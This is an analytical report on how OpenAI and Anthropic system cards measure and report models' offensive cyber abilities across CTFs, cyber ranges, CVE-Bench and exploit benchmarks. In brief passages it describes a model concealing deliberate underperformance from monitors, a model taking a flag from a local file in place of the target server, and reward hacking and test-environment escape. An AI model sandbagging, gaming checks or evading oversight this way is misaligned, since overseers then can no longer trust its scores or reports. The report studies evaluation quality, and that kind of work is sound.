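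OpenAI doesn't say whether the drop is in percent or in percentage points. A drop in points could take o4-mini's 41% at professional level below zero, so a relative drop is more likely. A relative drop would put o3's professional-level score at about 30% to 41% on the new set, instead of 59%.

GPT-5's 27% is just below that range. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 card that o3 was still the best model on the professional challenges and that GPT-5 did not appear to improve on earlier releases. ChatGPT agent was best at college level, where it had also slightly led o3 and o4-mini in July, which suggests that both cards use the same set of challenges.

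However, OpenAI does not repeat the July warning in its description of the CTFs for GPT-5. The description is almost the same as the one for o3, including the "over 100" public challenges, although the set of challenges had changed. One of the few differences is that the model works on a "Linux box" instead of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. This may be only a change of wording, since both come with common offensive tools. Someone who read only these two passages could not tell that the o3 and GPT-5 scores come from different tests.

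The 27% and the 76% are probably both professional scores, though this is an inference. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) names only a professional CTF test, and the arithmetic for GPT-5 is consistent with that level.

#### From 27% to 76%

The rise to 76% is harder to attribute. GPT-5-Codex, an earlier coding model, had reached 50%, so the improvement came in at least two steps. OpenAI describes Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. When a session nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, compaction condenses the session so the model can continue. OpenAI says this lets the model work over millions of tokens in a single task.

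In its announcement of the model, OpenAI credits compaction with better results in cybersecurity. Axios reports OpenAI's view that capabilities have risen particularly because models can work on their own for longer, which enables brute-force attacks. Some of the 49-point rise may therefore reflect much longer attempts. Attackers would still be able to do more with the product, but the limit on each attempt becomes the most important number missing from the December post's comparison.

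OpenAI's choice of GPT-5 as the starting point also makes progress look faster, because GPT-5 did worse than o3 on the professional challenges. The post reports a rise of 49 points in three months. If o3 would have scored 30% to 41% on the new set, OpenAI's best result rose by 35 to 46 points in the seven months from April to November.

Replacing the challenges could also affect risk verdicts. For o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI states that it compares the pass@12 result with thresholds from its Preparedness Framework, but it gives no figure for the CTF threshold. In April it judged that o3, which solved 59% of the professional challenges, had not succeeded sufficiently on them. If the threshold was a percentage and OpenAI kept it when it made the set harder, a model would have needed more skill to cross it in August than in April. OpenAI may have lowered the threshold to match, but it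 reports no such change in these passages.

### GPT-5.4 and the meaning of a lower bound

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) no longer states how many challenges the test contains. It describes "a test set of curated, publicly available CTF challenges" and gives no round limit. It reports only the professional level, and explains that OpenAI dropped the other two because models had become more capable and the company had invested in more rigorous benchmarks. That is a sensible reason, since o3 had already solved 89% of the old high-school set. Omitting the number of challenges is a bigger problem, because readers can't tell whether a small gap between two bars in the chart represents more than a challenge or two.

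OpenAI now says more about what the CTFs cannot show than it did in the GPT-4o card, whose cyber section has no list of limitations. It ran the CTFs alongside CVE-Bench and an emulated network, and lists limitations for each. It repeats its caution from the GPT-5.2-Codex card that CTFs don't test a whole campaign, and says the missing elements include phishing, disguising the attacker's behaviour and adapting to an opponent.

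OpenAI also describes its results as lower bounds across these cards. In the o1 card, it says that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer attempts or a different harness could reveal capabilities beyond those its tests found. In the CTF passages for o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it adds that better elicitation could "substantially increase observed performance". The GPT-5.4 card includes the general statement but not the one about CTFs.

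The statement is true of elicitation, but other errors push the score up. A model may reproduce a published solution from its training data, and the "best set" may include some luck. The score is at most a lower bound on how many of these public puzzles the model could solve with twelve attempts at each, not on its ability to break into a defended company.

A lower bound is also of little use if the true value could be far above it. OpenAI's 0% for o1-preview at college level was a valid lower bound in September 2024, but by December the same model had scored 25%. The September card gave no indication of how far above 0% the true value might be. METR, a research nonprofit that tested o1's general autonomy, gave a rough idea of how much its own results might understate the model's ability. OpenAI reports METR's estimate that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, even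 after METR had adapted its harness to the model. OpenAI gives no comparable estimate for its CTFs, but it could produce one by reading a sample of failed attempts and counting those that ended because of a tool error, a refusal or the round limit.

This matters more under the rule OpenAI applies to GPT-5.4. OpenAI writes that excelling on all three of its cyber tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to count as High, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. A model that doesn't excel on the CTFs therefore stays below High, whatever its other scores. This in effect makes a low score an upper bound on ability, although OpenAI presents its scores as lower bounds. Both can be true only if OpenAI's elicitation comes close to the model's real limit.

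This did not matter for GPT-5.4, which met OpenAI's warning thresholds on all three tests and was treated as High because OpenAI could not rule the capability out. For a weaker model, the classification would depend on the quality of the elicitation, and OpenAI now reports less about that. For o3 and ChatGPT agent, it listed custom training (including training to produce a helpful-only model), harness design and prompting, but for GPT-5.4 it lists only the last two. In one of GPT-5.4's biology tests, OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a success, to avoid underestimating the model, but it mentions no such correction for the CTFs.

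## OpenAI's cyber range, CVE-Bench and exploit benchmarks, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

A CTF tests one or two technical skills on a single target. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI added a cyber range, an emulated network of several machines in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole operation. By November, OpenAI was also reporting results on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of flaws in web applications.

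In the GPT-5.2-Codex card of December 2025, OpenAI explained why it uses three tests. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each one required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI uses CTFs to test discovery, the range to test automation and CVE-Bench to test consistency. Each test has its own scoring rule, so percentages are not comparable across tests.

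### The first range

The range began with two scenarios. The harder one imitated the network of a small online shop. The model started on one Linux machine and had to go through two servers to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. The easier one had only two Linux machines, and OpenAI described it as closer to a CTF than to a network exercise. The scenarios were difficult because the model had to find the weaknesses and work out the order in which to use them, though none of the individual steps was new.

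OpenAI ran both scenarios in three conditions. In the first, the model got only the goal and a login key. In the second it also got a rough plan, and in the third it got part of the code that solves the scenario. OpenAI ran 30 trials per condition for the shop and 16 for the smaller scenario. It reported pass@12 for the first two conditions and pass@1 for the third.

No model solved either scenario unaided or when given the plan. When given the solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. This is a better way to report hints than Anthropic's for Claude 3 because it shows how much help the models needed. Anthropic left out how often Claude 3 had received hints.

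The mix of metrics makes the effect of that help look smaller than it was. If a model solved the shop scenario in half its attempts with the solver code, OpenAI would report 50%. Under pass@12, the metric used for the other two conditions, the same performance would score above 99.9%. OpenAI doesn't explain why it mixed the metrics.

The zeros are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model that succeeds in 9.5% of its attempts has a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row, and its true pass@12 would be about 70%. In the smaller scenario, which had 16 trials, a model with a 17% success rate would have the same 5% chance of failing every trial, and its true pass@12 would be 89%. However, OpenAI tried the shop scenario with several versions of the models, with and without browsing and with and without refusals, and they all failed. If each version had its own 30 trials, the true success rate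 was probably well below 9.5%.

OpenAI also recorded how far the models got by searching the transcripts for milestones, such as finding a randomly generated password. Other necessary steps leave less clear traces, and OpenAI omitted some of them, so it calls the analysis "only a rough measure of progress". In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every milestone without help but still failed, so the final exploit was evidently not one of the milestones.

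### Fifteen scenarios, sixteen trials each

OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios for GPT-5 and enlarged it again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, OpenAI names and briefly describes 15 scenarios. A model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of the 15 (73.33%). All four models in the table passed the online shop scenario, which a year earlier no model had solved without the solver code.

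OpenAI reports only whether a model passed or failed each of the 15 scenarios, which total 240 trials. GPT-5.4 passed 11 scenarios. If it succeeded only once in each of those, it succeeded in 11 of the 240 trials, or 4.6%. If it succeeded every time in those scenarios, it succeeded in 176, or 73.3%. The combined pass rate would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how reliably the model succeeds.

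The rule turns even a low success rate into a likely pass:

| Success rate per trial | Chance of passing the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |

If a model has a 5% success rate on a scenario, two tests of it would give different results roughly half the time, and each changed result moves the combined rate by 6.7 points. OpenAI calls GPT-5.4 "a step down" from GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 80%, but their results differ on only one scenario. GPT-5.2-Codex passed another scenario that both later models failed. The later models may be worse at that scenario, but the difference could also be luck.

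The passage on the range also omits the tool list, the step limit and whether the model could browse. It contains no results with hints and no milestones, so readers don't know how close GPT-5.4 came to completing the four scenarios it failed.

#### The changing number of scenarios

Adding scenarios can lower a model's combined pass rate even if its results on the earlier scenarios stay the same. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a combined rate of 72.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex from the December card, but the GPT-5.4 card lists 53.33% for the same model. Eight passes would explain both figures, since 8 out of 11 is 72.7% and 8 out of 15 is 53.33%. The table in the GPT-5.4 card supports this explanation, because GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four of the scenarios where GPT-5.2 Thinking has a dash instead of a result.

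OpenAI appears to count those dashes as failures. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven of the 11 scenarios that have a result (64%), but its combined rate is 47%, or seven out of 15.

Comparing cyber range rates from different cards could easily mislead a reader. VentureBeat gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 81.8% on the range, yet OpenAI placed that model below High and treated GPT-5.4, with 73.33%, as High. The other two tests also counted towards those classifications, but the older model probably scored higher on the range only because it faced fewer scenarios.

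#### A network without defenders

Requiring only one success in 16 attempts is reasonable for an early warning, because a stricter rule could miss a model that is just beginning to complete such operations. But a pass under this rule is weak evidence of how an attack on a real company would go, because a failed attempt has no consequences in most of the range. OpenAI acknowledges that the scenarios lack the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. They also have fewer distractions than a network that people have used for years, which makes the right path easier to find.

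One scenario does react to the intruder by temporarily locking out a model that sets off too many alarms. GPT-5.5 passed it in April 2026, after GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had failed. The scoring rule counts one success in 16 trials as a pass, so GPT-5.5 could have failed the other 15. The number of successes would be more informative. OpenAI gives that number in the GPT-5.5 card for a result from UK AISI's own range, reporting one success in ten attempts.

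### CVE-Bench and consistency

The web benchmark, introduced in *CVE-Bench* (2025), has two settings. In the one-day setting, the model gets a description of the flaw, and in the zero-day setting, it has to find the flaw itself. "Zero-day" usually means a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, but the flaws in CVE-Bench are all publicly known, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them.

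OpenAI uses the zero-day setting and withholds the application's source code, so the model has to probe the site from outside. For both GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and reported pass@1 over three attempts.

In the original paper, agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting, which withholds the description, and up to 25% in the one-day setting, which provides it. But one agent, AutoGPT, did better without the description because it found easier flaws than the ones the designers intended.

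OpenAI gives cost and the risk of detection as its reasons for wanting consistency. It also says its own security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward, and the aim is therefore to measure how dependably a model can exploit them.

OpenAI gives no reason in the GPT-5.4 card for counting one success in 12 attempts as a pass on the CTFs. A possible reason, inferred from the skill the CTFs represent, is that an attacker who finds a working exploit can reuse it, so the earlier failures matter little.

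Even pass@1 doesn't fully show consistency. VentureBeat reports 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which is 89 successes and 13 failures over three attempts at each of 34 challenges. The model could have solved as few as 21 challenges every time, if each failure fell on a different challenge, or as many as 29, if the failures fell on as few challenges as possible. OpenAI has the data to report how many challenges a model solved in all three attempts.

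*CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving hacking agents, uses version 2.1.0 of the benchmark because auditors had found problems with the validity of the original evaluation. OpenAI was still using version 1.0 for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Keeping the old version makes it easier to compare OpenAI's models with one another, but the same faults may raise all their scores. OpenAI states which version it uses, so readers can look up what the auditors found.

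OpenAI also notes that CVE-Bench covers only web applications. It considers flaws in web applications less useful to attackers overall than flaws in operating systems and their kernels, the core programs that control a computer.

### Ruling out Critical

By April 2026 the three tests had become too easy. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 range scenarios, and OpenAI did not run the CTFs on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already saturated them. OpenAI attributes the higher range score to GPT-5.5's persistence. Persistence depends on how long an attempt may last, but OpenAI gives no step limit for the range.

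OpenAI already treated its models as High, so it had to show that they were below Critical, the next level in its framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI added VulnLMP, an internal test in which the model searches widely used software for unknown flaws and tries to exploit them. The test harness can pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, and some campaigns lasted several days. GPT-5.5 found promising leads but did not produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI treats this as evidence that the model is below the Critical threshold.

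That failure is hard to weigh because OpenAI doesn't say how many targets, attempts, hours or tokens the campaigns involved. It says the campaigns were supervised and redirected, but not whether by people or software. If people helped and GPT-5.5 still failed, the case against rating it Critical is stronger.

#### The range disappears

OpenAI still included the range in the May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, but omitted it from the July card for GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the largest of which is Sol. OpenAI gives no reason in its account of the tests, but it was probably saturation, since GPT-5.5 had solved all but one scenario.

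But OpenAI had chosen the range to test end-to-end attacks, which are one of its three skills and part of its definitions of both High and Critical. From July onwards, its own reported tests mainly cover finding and exploiting flaws in individual programs, and outside evaluators supply the results on longer operations across a network.

OpenAI kept CVE-Bench for GPT-5.6 and replaced the CTFs with 63 harder ones that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a large computing budget. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set. The description doesn't include the number of attempts or the scoring rule. Solving 61 of the 63 challenges would give 96.8%, so the score may be an average over several attempts or a count over fewer challenges, such as 58 out of 60.

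### The exploit benchmarks

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also ran three public benchmarks that test whether a model can find flaws or turn them into exploits. These were for information only and had no threshold. OpenAI had quoted scores from two of them in June, when it launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%.

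In September, these benchmarks became part of the main evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company classified as Critical. OpenAI retired the CTFs and CVE-Bench because they were saturated, and replaced VulnLMP with the new benchmarks and tests led by its own experts. The table shows the conditions stated in the two cards.

| Benchmark | Task | Success rule | Attempts | Budget |
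|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, given the source code and the fix | Credit for up to 16 stages | 5 | No limit stated |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws, given a description and an input that triggers each one | Full code execution through the intended flaw | Not stated | Two and six hours for GPT-5.6; a token cap of unstated size for Astra |
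| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two such engines, given the relevant source files and the broad type of flaw | An input that triggers the right flaw | pass@1 for GPT-5.6 | Scores plotted against tokens for GPT-5.6 |
| SRE-Bench (Astra only) | Work out what 262 compiled programs do, without their source code | All six objectives met | pass@1 and pass@4 | Token total for all four attempts |
| Sandbox Bench (Astra only) | Exploit 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, given the source code | Recovered flag | Not stated | Not stated |

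This reporting clearly improves on the CTF passages by accounting for the tokens a model uses. For ExploitGym, OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens the model wrote, so readers can compare two models at the same budget and see whether more compute would help. For SRE-Bench, it adds up the tokens from all four attempts, including the failures, which an attacker would also have to pay for.

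The benchmarks vary a lot in how much help they give the model. In ExploitBench, the model sees the fix for the flaw, which largely reveals where the flaw is. In ExploitGym, it starts with an input that triggers the flaw. High scores on these two show that a model can exploit a flaw once someone has found it, while SEC-Bench Pro comes closer to testing whether a model can find the flaw itself.

#### What changed between July and September

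OpenAI changed all three benchmarks it carried over from GPT-5.6. For ExploitBench, it had previously combined the stages a model reached across its five runs and divided the total by 16. In the Astra card, any run that achieves full code execution earns all 16 points. A model that achieved this but showed only 12 of the stages would now score 100% for that flaw instead of 75%. OpenAI also updated the test infrastructure, and it says the changes raise scores slightly overall.

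For ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the time limit and kept only a cap on tokens. It also moved to a version of the benchmark that keeps the model offline and prevents it from installing software. OpenAI says these restrictions reduce reward hacking and give the model fewer ways to escape the test environment. The extra time may help a model solve more challenges, though it may solve fewer if it can't install a tool it needs.

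OpenAI replaced the grader for SEC-Bench Pro because the public one couldn't trace flaws accurately to their source, which capped scores. A second AI agent now reads the transcript and checks whether repairing the intended code stops the attack. The new grader is probably fairer. Like the July grader, which used a language model to classify submissions, it relies on another model's judgement, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that is correct.

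Comparing Sol's scores in the July card with Astra's in the September card doesn't measure progress. But OpenAI describes each change, which it did not do when o1-preview's college score went from 0% to 25%.

#### A perfect score and a borrowed flaw

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons. If the benchmark's 41 flaws were equally hard for it, its success rate per run was probably above 40%. At 40%, it would have had only about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs on every flaw.

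OpenAI warns that Astra's memory of published flaws may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw it remembered in the same engine. OpenAI cites this as an example of inflation, so the run presumably counted as a success. It would have failed on ExploitGym, where a judge has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

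Both rules are defensible, because the older flaw would help a real attacker, but only against software that nobody has updated. To test Astra without such memories, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ends. Astra again achieved code execution much more often than Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI doesn't say in its description how many flaws this newer set contains.

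SRE-Bench avoids the problem by using programs that its makers wrote privately. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 challenges and Sol solved 68.7%. However, the challenges come from only 19 programs, compiled and protected in different ways. A model that understands one program has an advantage on all its variants, so the results are weaker evidence than 262 separate tests would provide.

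Sandbox Bench is smaller still, with 22 targets. Astra succeeded on 10 and Sol on one. Treating the targets as a sample from a larger pool gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 65% for Astra's success rate. OpenAI doesn't name the software because all but one of the flaws were still unknown to the public. That is a good reason to keep the targets secret, but not to withhold the number of attempts.

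#### Refusals and safeguards

OpenAI doesn't say in its account of these cyber tests whether it used a helpful-only version of Astra or switched off the filters around the model. For the first cyber range, in 2025, it reported results both with and without refusals.

Refusals can lower a score substantially. On one set of biology questions in the Astra card, the model scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. If Astra also refused some of the cyber challenges, its 10 out of 22 on Sandbox Bench understates what it can do. Refusals could have lowered the near-perfect scores only slightly.

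Another reason to be careful with low scores is that when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose and conceal this, OpenAI's monitors rarely noticed. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed in secret. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when instructed to, but it doesn't show that Astra did so in the cyber tests.

#### The expert-led tests

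OpenAI describes the set-up more fully for two tests, supervised by its own experts, in which Astra had to attack a browser and an operating-system kernel, both widely used and well defended. The model ran in OpenAI's standard Codex harness at a high reasoning setting, with web access, common security tools and up to 64 copies of itself working in parallel. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. VulnLMP had left it unclear whether people directed the model's work, and this rule removes that doubt for these two tests.

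Astra produced a working kernel exploit within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to produce a browser exploit, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it did so on its own in another 12 hours.

OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it made or whether Astra failed against other targets. One success shows that the model can do this, but OpenAI's first route to Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI describes only two targets from its own expert-led tests. Knowing how many targets Astra failed against would help readers judge how far the result extends.

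## Anthropic's custom challenges and Cybench, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5

For Claude 3, Anthropic described six classes of cyber task and published one score. By the end of 2025 it was testing its models on dozens of CTF challenges. Outside specialists had written some of these privately for Anthropic, which made it less likely that models had memorised the solutions. Others came from Cybench, a public benchmark that lets outsiders compare developers. In a post on its red-team work, Anthropic reports that in less than a year Claude went from solving under a quarter of a public set of high-school challenges to solving nearly all of them. The company is confident the improvement was real because it also tested Claude on challenges developed in-house.

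Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no card of its own. Anthropic instead extended the Claude 3 card twice in 2024, in June for the first version and in October for an upgraded version with the same name. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describes the model as an evolution of the Claude 3 family. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), two government institutes, tested the upgraded version's cyber ability before release. Anthropic later ran that version and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same challenges and published both sets of scores.

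### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card of February 2025, Anthropic reports on 33 CTF challenges and three cyber ranges. Its main partner was the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which identifies itself as the "expert partners" the card mentions.

The partners wrote all the binary exploitation challenges, in which the model attacks insecure software on a remote server. Anthropic says this guarantees they are absent from the training data. The cryptography and network challenges are also custom-made. External experts picked the reverse engineering challenges from recent competitions, so solutions may be online. Anthropic doesn't say where the web challenges came from.

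| Category | Easy challenges solved | Medium challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 6 of 7 | 1 of 1 |
| Cryptography | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Binary exploitation | 5 of 11 | 0 of 2 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Network | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Cyber ranges | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 13 of 23 | 4 of 13 |

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 11 of the easy challenges and 2 of the medium ones. The difficulty levels come from SOLVE, a scoring system by Pattern Labs that rates each challenge from 0 to 10 on factors such as how hard the flaw is to find and how much expertise the solver needs.

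Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model found the flag in at least one of 30 attempts, or one of five for the ranges. The 30-attempt rule is generous because a model that succeeds on only 2% of attempts has a 45% chance of solving the challenge. Anthropic notes that success after many attempts on the network challenges may not directly help novices, who need the model to work without many attempts.

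The failures are more informative for the same reason. If the model had even a 2.5% chance of solving each of the four network challenges on any one attempt, it would have had only about a 5% chance of failing all 120 attempts.

Anthropic read some of the transcripts to look for false results. In one binary exploitation challenge, the model had trouble connecting to the target server, searched the local machine and found the flag in a file. Anthropic calls this a way to "cheat" but doesn't say whether it counted this solve among the five in that category. The case also suggests that the test environment may have been faulty, which could have caused failures elsewhere.

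#### Tools and the rule for harder tests

The model worked on Kali Linux with standard security software, Bash, Python, a code editor and a tool for running several terminal sessions at once. The harness also prompted it to reflect on its work. Anthropic tested both the production model and a helpful-only version to make sure safety measures did not affect the results, but it doesn't say which version produced the published scores. It also doesn't report any step limit, token budget or rule on internet access.

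Anthropic's written rule was to run harder challenges only if the model solved medium challenges in the network category, in binary exploitation and in at least one other category, or if experts judged that it was already a significant step up for unskilled attackers. The network and binary exploitation categories had two medium challenges each, so apart from the experts' judgement, the decision depended largely on four challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the four, and Anthropic did not run the hard challenges.

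The three ranges had 25 to 50 machines each. Anthropic used Incalmo, a harness that handles the low-level steps of an attack so that the model can focus on planning. The model had to extract all the target data to succeed, which it did in at least one of five trials on each of two ranges. Anthropic warns that Incalmo doesn't yet work outside these scenarios and does not treat the result as a sign of immediate harm.

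### Claude 4 and the missing ten challenges

Anthropic again reported results by category for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. It kept the rule of 30 attempts and used a similar set of tools. The totals in this table are sums of its category figures.

| Category | Challenges | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 8 | 7 |
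| Binary exploitation | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Network | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 31 | 25 |

The set now included 14 hard challenges, of which Opus 4 solved three. Anthropic doesn't mention the earlier rule for running them. It revised the human completion times used to set the difficulty levels, and calls the new estimates "very rough". An easy challenge meant less than three hours of work in February and less than an hour and a half in May.

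Unlike the earlier results, these combine public and private challenges. Anthropic says the category figures include Cybench, where Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 challenges, so at least nine of its 31 solves must be on private challenges, of which the table contains at least 19. The exact numbers depend on how many Cybench challenges belong to forensics and miscellaneous, two categories that Anthropic lists without results. Without a separate private score, readers lose the main benefit of private challenges.

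Anthropic also reports less about the ranges. It says Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three, but gives no number. It says it did not test Sonnet 4 on them. It also says it monitored for refusals and saw no loss of performance from them, instead of comparing the production model with a helpful-only version.

#### What the July post adds

Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), is a one-paragraph post. It says that Opus 4 had become better at changing its approach and carrying out multi-step attacks, but still lost track of long plans when something unexpected happened. It refers readers to Irregular's own report, *From Scripts to Strategy*, for the details.

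That report puts Opus 4 at 31 out of 48 challenges (65%) and Sonnet 4 at 25 out of 48 (52%). The card gives the same numbers of solved challenges, but its categories add up to 58 challenges, which would make the scores 53% and 43%. Irregular's 80% for Opus 4 on web challenges matches the card's 12 out of 15, so the ten missing challenges must come from other categories.

The two documents also differ on what the challenges were. Irregular describes all 48 as part of its own evaluation suite, while Anthropic says its category figures include Cybench. If all 31 solves were on Irregular's private challenges, none could be on Cybench. Neither company explains the difference. Anthropic revised the card in July and September, but the cyber section still has the counts from the original May version.

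According to the report, Irregular instructed the models to run several reconnaissance commands in each turn, because they otherwise ran only a few at a time and used up their limited context. Opus 4 followed this instruction well and so needed fewer turns, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically still ran only two or three simple commands per turn. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better use of a limited budget, although Irregular gives neither the size of that budget nor the number of attempts. Anthropic doesn't mention the instruction in the card's cyber section.

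Irregular also gives approximate success rates for one multi-step web challenge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in less than 1% of attempts, Sonnet 4 succeeded rarely and Opus 4 succeeded in well over half. The 30-attempt rule hides most of these differences. If "rarely" means 5%, Sonnet 4 had a 79% chance of solving the challenge under that rule, and the card would then show it as equal to Opus 4. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at all, Irregular must have run more than 100 attempts to get a rate below 1%, so it has more data on some challenges than the card's 30 attempts suggest.

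The report also explains why attempts failed, which the card does not do for Claude 4. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a script that skipped a large part of the network it was meant to search. In another, it found that a folder was missing, fixed the problem and then abandoned its original plan. These cases show that some failures came from carelessness rather than a lack of security knowledge, so a better harness might prevent them.

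### Sonnet 4.5 and a different metric

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in September 2025, and its card again separates the public and private results. The private set has 23 challenges that Anthropic developed with Irregular. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* groups its challenges into three types, while Anthropic splits them by the usual CTF categories and by difficulty.

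Anthropic now plots the average pass@1 for each group instead of counting the challenges a model solved at least once in 30 attempts. The new metric shows how reliable a model is, but its results can't be compared directly with those in earlier cards. A challenge solved once in 30 attempts counted as one solved challenge under the old metric, but its pass@1 is only about 0.03. Anthropic partly makes up for the lost comparison by including older Claude models in the charts.

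The text doesn't give the number of challenges in each category or of attempts behind each average, so readers can't tell how much a single challenge could change the height of a bar. Anthropic writes that performance on the hardest challenges, rated "expert", remained near zero.

Anthropic removed the Incalmo harness from the cyber ranges and gave the models only a Bash shell on Kali Linux, which makes the task harder. But a model now succeeds if it obtains at least one critical asset, which is easier than extracting all the target data, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to. Anthropic also reports what share of the assets each model took and in how many of five trials it succeeded, which are better measures than a single pass. The charts leave out five other networks on which every model failed, but Anthropic discloses them in the text and treats them as evidence that the model can't yet run most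 attacks on its own.

Anthropic is more precise about conditions for CyberGym, a public benchmark of known flaws in open-source software. It allowed $2 per attempt, a context window of 200,000 tokens and up to ten restarts with a summary of the previous work. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic's post about the same model, reports that the score rises from 28.9% with one attempt under the $2 limit to 66.7% with 30 attempts and no limit. Thirty attempts at a task cost about $45. In the card, Anthropic concludes that looser token limits, better harnesses and repeated attempts may already amount to a "sizable overhang", or ability that existing tests don't capture. It gives no such budget for Cybench or the private challenges, so readers can't judge how much of the overhang applies to them.

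Anthropic tested several checkpoints from different stages of training, including helpful-only ones, and took the best score from any of them into account in its overall assessment. The published results come from the final model unless Anthropic says otherwise.

### Old text in the Opus 4.5 card

In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic returns to the format of the Claude 4 card from May and apparently reuses much of its text. The written descriptions give the same number of challenges in each category as the May card, but the chart captions give different numbers.

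| Category | Challenges in the text | Challenges in the chart captions |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 15 | 13 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 18 |
| Binary exploitation | 9 | 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 6 |
| Network | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 58 | 50 |

Leaving out a few broken challenges could explain four of these differences, but not the growth in the network category. The captions are more likely to be right, since Anthropic presumably made the charts from the new data. The text also reports "the first successful solve of a (non-assisted) network challenge by a Claude model" in the new model's evaluations, but Anthropic had already announced the same first in May, when Opus 4 solved two network challenges.

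The differences are large enough to affect a score. A model that solved 12 web challenges would score 80% using the text's count and 92% using the caption's. More importantly, the error casts doubt on other conditions that Anthropic repeats from May in the same section, including the 30-attempt rule and the number of Cybench challenges.

### How many of the 40 Cybench challenges

Cybench is the only one of these tests that appears in all four cards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, but Anthropic never ran all 40 of its challenges.

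| Card | Challenges run | Reason for leaving some out | Trials | Result in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 34, but 30 in the pass@k chart | None given | Not stated | 15 solved at least once; 14 by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | 39 | Infrastructure and time | 30 | 22 solved by each model |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 37 | Infrastructure | Up to 30 | Above 80% at pass@30 |
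| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 39 | Infrastructure and time | 30, according to the general description | 82% at pass@1; 60% for Sonnet 4.5 |

Anthropic doesn't identify the missing challenges in any of these passages. It could plausibly have left out one or three challenges because of practical problems, and there is no sign that it chose them to improve a score. But percentages based on different sets of challenges aren't directly comparable.

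In some comparisons, the excluded challenges can't change which model did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 challenges, and Opus 4 solved 22 of 39. At least 33 of the 34 must also be among the 39, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was untested on at most six of the 39. Even if it had solved all six, it would have solved at most 21 of the 39. Opus 4 therefore did better whichever challenges were excluded, though it may also have had more attempts.

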